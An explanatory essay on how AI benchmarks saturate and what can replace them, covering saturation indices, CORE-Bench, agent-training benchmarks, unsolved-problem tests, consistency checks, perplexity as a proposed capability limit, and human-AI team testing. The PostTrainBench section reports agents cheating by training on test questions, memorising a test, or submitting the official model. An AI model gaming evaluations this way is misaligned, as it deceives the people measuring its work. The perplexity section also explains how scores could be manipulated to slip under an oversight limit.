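These counts depend heavily on the standard error, which Akhtar and colleagues calculated using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 93%. Their formula treats it as a test of 100 questions, so the standard error is 3.2 points, R is 0.93 and the index is 0.42. With all 10,000 questions counted, the standard error is 0.32 points and the index is almost zero. They made the adjustment to keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the comparison. Using the full number of questions hardly changed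 the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from "very low" to "very high". The order is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Programs passed the human score on ImageNet before the benchmark saturated, but leading models can get similar scores far below the human score, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because better models may spread the scores out again. Their index does not distinguish stagnation from saturation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

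Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, though that difference could be due to chance. Secret test sets gave no visible protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them. Larger tests had a lower index, partly because the formula gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

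Saturation is good news if it means that models have mastered the task, but it creates a problem for regulators. In slides for a 2026 conference, Akhtar and colleagues warn that a fixed list of benchmarks in a law often cannot be updated as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

### Keeping or replacing a saturated test

A test that can no longer rank models by accuracy may still be useful for comparing them in other ways. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with CORE-Bench, in which an AI agent must reproduce a result from a research paper by running the paper's code. The best agent completed all 39 tasks in the latest version, and the next four each completed 38. One of those four cost about 60% less than another. In repeated tests, five agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%.

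The strong agents also exposed faults in the test. Of the 45 tasks in the earlier version, 15 had errors, such as wrong official answers, and 20 allowed shortcuts. Earlier agents had seldom got far enough to encounter these problems. Results also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 completed 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's own agent software and 51% with another package, a far larger difference than any between the leading models.

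None of this shows whether a model could do harder work, which can only be tested with new questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out in a working paper, *The Benchmark Ceiling*, that a question separates the leading models only if it is close to the limit of what they can do. If every leading model can answer the same 900 of 1,000 questions, only the other 100 can affect the ranking. As models improve, fewer people are able to write such questions. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of writing them therefore rises faster and faster, but they assume this in their mathematical model rather than prove it.

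One solution is to stop relying on people who can do the task. Older reasoning tests used only text, had answers that were easy to mark, took experts a few hours at most and stayed within the experts' abilities. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends giving up at least one of these features. A test that isn't limited to what experts can do can continue past human performance.

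### Optimisation tasks

In an optimisation task, the aim is to make something as good as possible, so the scale can continue past the best human solution. AlgoTune asks models to speed up numerical programs. If a model cuts a program's running time from 12 seconds to 4, its version is 3 times as fast, whether or not any person has written one that fast. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) notes that models achieved moderate speedups on AlgoTune but no new algorithms.

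One benchmark tests whether AI agents can train other models. An agent gets a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and must train it to do well on a particular test. The agent has ten hours, one graphics processor and internet access, but no starting code or training data. The benchmark uses four small base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, writing and health advice. The results are compared with the scores of the official versions of the same models, which their makers trained to follow instructions.

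For each of the seven tests, Rank and colleagues average the scores over the four base models. They then combine the seven averages, giving each test a weight proportional to

1 / (official models' score − base models' score)

Base models score 1.7% on the competition mathematics test and official models 29.2%, a gap of 27.5 points. The gap on the tool use test is 83.5 points. Closing the whole gap on any one test adds 6.2 points to the total, so a point on the tool use test counts about a third as much as a point on the mathematics test.

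*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system in which several agents plan, run and review training experiments, and gives newer scores for other agents.

| Agent or model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Base models without training | 7.5 |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer, November 2026 | 39.0 |
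| Official models | 51.1 |

The best score was 36% of the way from the base models' score to the official models' in March, and 72% of the way in November. Early gains are the easiest because base models often fail by giving answers in the wrong format, and a few worked examples raise their score by more than ten points without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions, and thought getting from there to 50 would be much harder. TrainExplorer's score is nearly halfway from 30 to 50.

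The score of 51.1 is a poor measure of what human engineers could do at the same task. The official models had to be good at many things, and their makers used thousands of hours of processor time. An agent has only ten hours but needs to do well on just one test. Because of that narrower goal, an agent was able to train one of Google's small models to score 89% on tool use, compared with 67% for Google's own version. A fair human baseline would give engineers the same ten hours and a single test to train for.

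The scale is also less open-ended than it looks, because each of the seven tests has a maximum score. Three of the systems compared in *TrainExplorer* already average over 90% on tool use, which leaves little room for improvement, but the best score on the competition mathematics test is still under 12%.

Agents can also raise their score by cheating. Rank and colleagues had a language model check the agents' work, and it flagged 23 cases of training on test questions or close copies of them. One agent loaded an entire science test and repeated it ten times so that its model would memorise the answers. Another gave up on training and submitted the official model. Any run caught cheating gets the base model's score, but the checker can miss cheating or flag runs that didn't cheat.

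Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That may be true, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the second-highest score, had no flags.

A method that scores well on one test may not be useful elsewhere. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a weak model teaches a stronger one to judge which of two chat replies is better. The score is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if the student reaches its full ability. Two researchers reached 0.23 in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. When Anthropic tried their best method on other tasks, it scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on computer code. It produced no statistically significant improvement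 on a full-sized Anthropic model. The agents had probably found a method that suited the small models in the experiment, which would have been hard to tell from the 0.97 alone.

Models did much worse on a test of whether they could invent a general training method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method that it had not seen, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

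### Problems that nobody has solved

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes some work to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. A computer program can check a proposed solution to each one, so the testers don't have to know the answer.

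Epoch AI says that unsolved mathematics problems are hard to devise and may not suit a simple accuracy score, but that each one makes a valuable case study. A percentage would be hard to interpret because a problem that hundreds of mathematicians have failed to solve over a century could count the same as one that three people worked on for a month. The test also cannot rank models if none of them solves anything, and a problem loses most of its value as a test once its solution is public.

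Many important questions also have no answer that a program can check directly. If a conjecture says that no number has a certain property, one number with that property refutes it, and a program can check that number. Showing that the conjecture is true takes a proof. Proof checkers such as Lean extend automatic checking to proofs. The author writes every step in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

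OpenAI tried this kind of test on a large scale in October 2026. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, then withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. People have to check the arguments in the other 400 or so by reading them.

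The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems, but this figure is hard to compare with anything else. It includes both partial progress and full solutions, and it would have been higher if the problems had been easier. There is also no meaningful human score. People score zero because the problems were chosen for being unsolved, but mathematicians might well have solved some of the 4,000 if they had given each one serious attention. The solutions are much better evidence of the model's ability than the percentage. A correct proof of a problem that many people had worked on shows that the model did something they had not managed, regardless of what else was on the list.

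### Finding errors without an answer key

In other cases nobody can check any single answer, but several answers may contradict each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one forecast is wrong, even though we don't know which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a method, which takes a relation that must hold between the true answers to several questions and searches for questions on which the model's answers break it.

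One test checked whether Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person, rates positions consistently. Leela rates positions from −1 (loss) to +1 (win), as AlphaGo's value network did. Even a novice can tell that some pairs of positions must have the same value. Without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't change a position's value. If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who should win. Playing the best move cannot change that either, so Leela's rating should stay about the same after the move it recommends.

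| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The size of a contradiction also gives a minimum for the error. If two ratings should be equal but differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more.

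Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also searched for contradictions by repeatedly modifying the positions with the worst ones. In one run, this raised the share of board rotations and reflections whose evaluations differed by more than 0.75 from 0.01% to 0.09%.

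The method also works for forecasts of future events. The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, so if a model gives 60% and 55%, at least one figure is too high by 7.5 points or more. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was off by more than 20 points on 11% of 175 such pairs.

It did much worse on a check with conditional probabilities. For any two events A and B,

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

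If a model gives event A a 30% chance, event B a 50% chance, and A a 40% chance if B happens, then the chance of both happening is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The chance of B if A happens must therefore be 0.2/0.3, or 67%. GPT-4's answers clearly broke this rule in 59% of 51 cases.

A model that answered 50% to every question would pass both of these checks and be useless as a forecaster. Training a model to pass one check also may not improve its results on the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to think about each question together with its opposite, large errors on opposites fell from 11% to 3%. Large errors on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17%, but there were only 104 questions, so that rise could be chance.

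Fluri and colleagues conclude that a model with such contradictions cannot be trusted to be absolutely correct. This is true, but absolute correctness is a very strict standard for a chess program that beats everyone. A rare error matters more when somebody is looking for it. The ring attack on KataGo, for example, worked because the attacker could keep steering the game towards positions that the program evaluated incorrectly.

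### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and it needs no human score or answer key because the text itself supplies the answers. The model reads a passage and, before each new word, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (In practice it predicts tokens, which may be only parts of words.) If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the words that actually came next, then

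perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which would require predicting every word with certainty. No model can reach that on new text, because writers are never completely predictable.

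Perplexity scores are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text, divided in the same way. If another model splits those three words into six tokens and gives the whole passage the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity per token is 2, although it predicts the passage no better. The text must also be new to the models, since a model that had memorised the passage would score close to 1.

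At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that continues to fall long after a model has passed people on ordinary tests.

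Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the problem. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

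The Go programs support the first objection. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted professionals' moves less accurately than a network trained to imitate them, but it became the stronger player. Perplexity on human writing likewise measures how well a model predicts people, not how well it solves problems. A company could improve its model by training it on problems with checkable answers, or by giving it more computing time per answer, and perplexity might barely change. For the same reason, a limit would make reinforcement learning more attractive.

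A company that wanted to stay under a limit could easily manipulate its model's perplexity to make the model look worse. If a model gives the right word a probability of 80% each time, its perplexity is 1.25. If the company lowers that probability to 50% and spreads the rest over many other words, the perplexity rises to 2, but the right word is still the model's first choice. Inspectors with full access could catch a trick this crude, but they would find it harder to account for abilities that come from other kinds of training. Perplexity is therefore more useful for comparing models trained in similar ways than as the only basis for a limit.

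### Testing people and AI together

In all these tests, the AI works alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this steers developers towards systems that replace people, and that researchers should put more effort into measuring what people and AI achieve together. Such tests tend to reward confident answers, and they give developers little reason to build systems that ask useful questions, admit uncertainty or help the user learn.

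People may do better with a less accurate AI if its mistakes are easier to spot. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and its user corrects half of its mistakes, so the pair is right 95% of the time. Another system is right 93% of the time, but its mistakes are harder to spot and the user corrects only one in seven, so the pair is right 94% of the time. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 experimental study which found that improving an AI's accuracy when it works alone can make the team less effective.

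The proposal is to measure three things: how well a person and an AI do a task as a team, what happens to the person (for example, whether they learn or come to rely on the AI too much), and how smoothly the two work together. It would keep tests of AI alone for quick screening, use simulated users in early development, and add tests with real people before a system's release.

The most obvious objection is cost. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers could share equipment, recruit volunteers online, and test only some versions of a model with real people. They admit that simulated users do not get tired or make mistakes as people do. Another objection is that people vary so much that results would be hard to reproduce. Having each person work both with and without AI helps control for this variation, though researchers would also need to measure how skilled each person is at using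 AI.

Critics might also say that good collaboration is subjective, or that no single test can cover all its forms. Kulveit and colleagues suggest combining questionnaires with things an observer can count, such as errors caught, and choosing measures to suit the work. For example, someone supervising an AI needs to notice its mistakes, while two partners writing a program together need to communicate quickly. Some researchers may think this subject belongs to specialists in how people use computers, not to AI research. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those specialists rely on surveys and trained observers, which would not work for hundreds of systems on a public ranking.

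These answers are reasonable, but they do not make such tests cheap. The broader claim, that different tests would lead companies to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, is less certain because companies have strong financial reasons to automate work, whatever researchers measure.

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind alongside their study of CORE-Bench. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each person worked on ten papers, five with an AI agent running GPT-5.4 and five with only ordinary web searches. Nadgir and colleagues assigned the papers and conditions at random, and every paper had at least one attempt under each condition.

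Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002). The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit, while none of those with AI did.

All five participants had co-written the study and knew when they were using AI, so their expectations may have affected how fast they worked. The papers they reproduced had to use one of two programming languages and need less than 45 minutes of computing. Nadgir and colleagues had no independently verified results for the papers, so they measured speed but could not tell whether the reproductions were correct. They also point out that people who reproduce a study by hand learn how its code and data work, a benefit the timings don't measure.

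In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, a person started the agent and it did all the work. In most of the others, people gave only small suggestions or answered a few questions, though one agent made major errors and needed redirecting. Most of the time saved therefore came from automation rather than teamwork. The agent never worked without a person available, so the experiment cannot show how much the people added. In the first test that Kulveit and colleagues propose, participants would fix real software problems alone or with AI, and the AI would also try them by itself.
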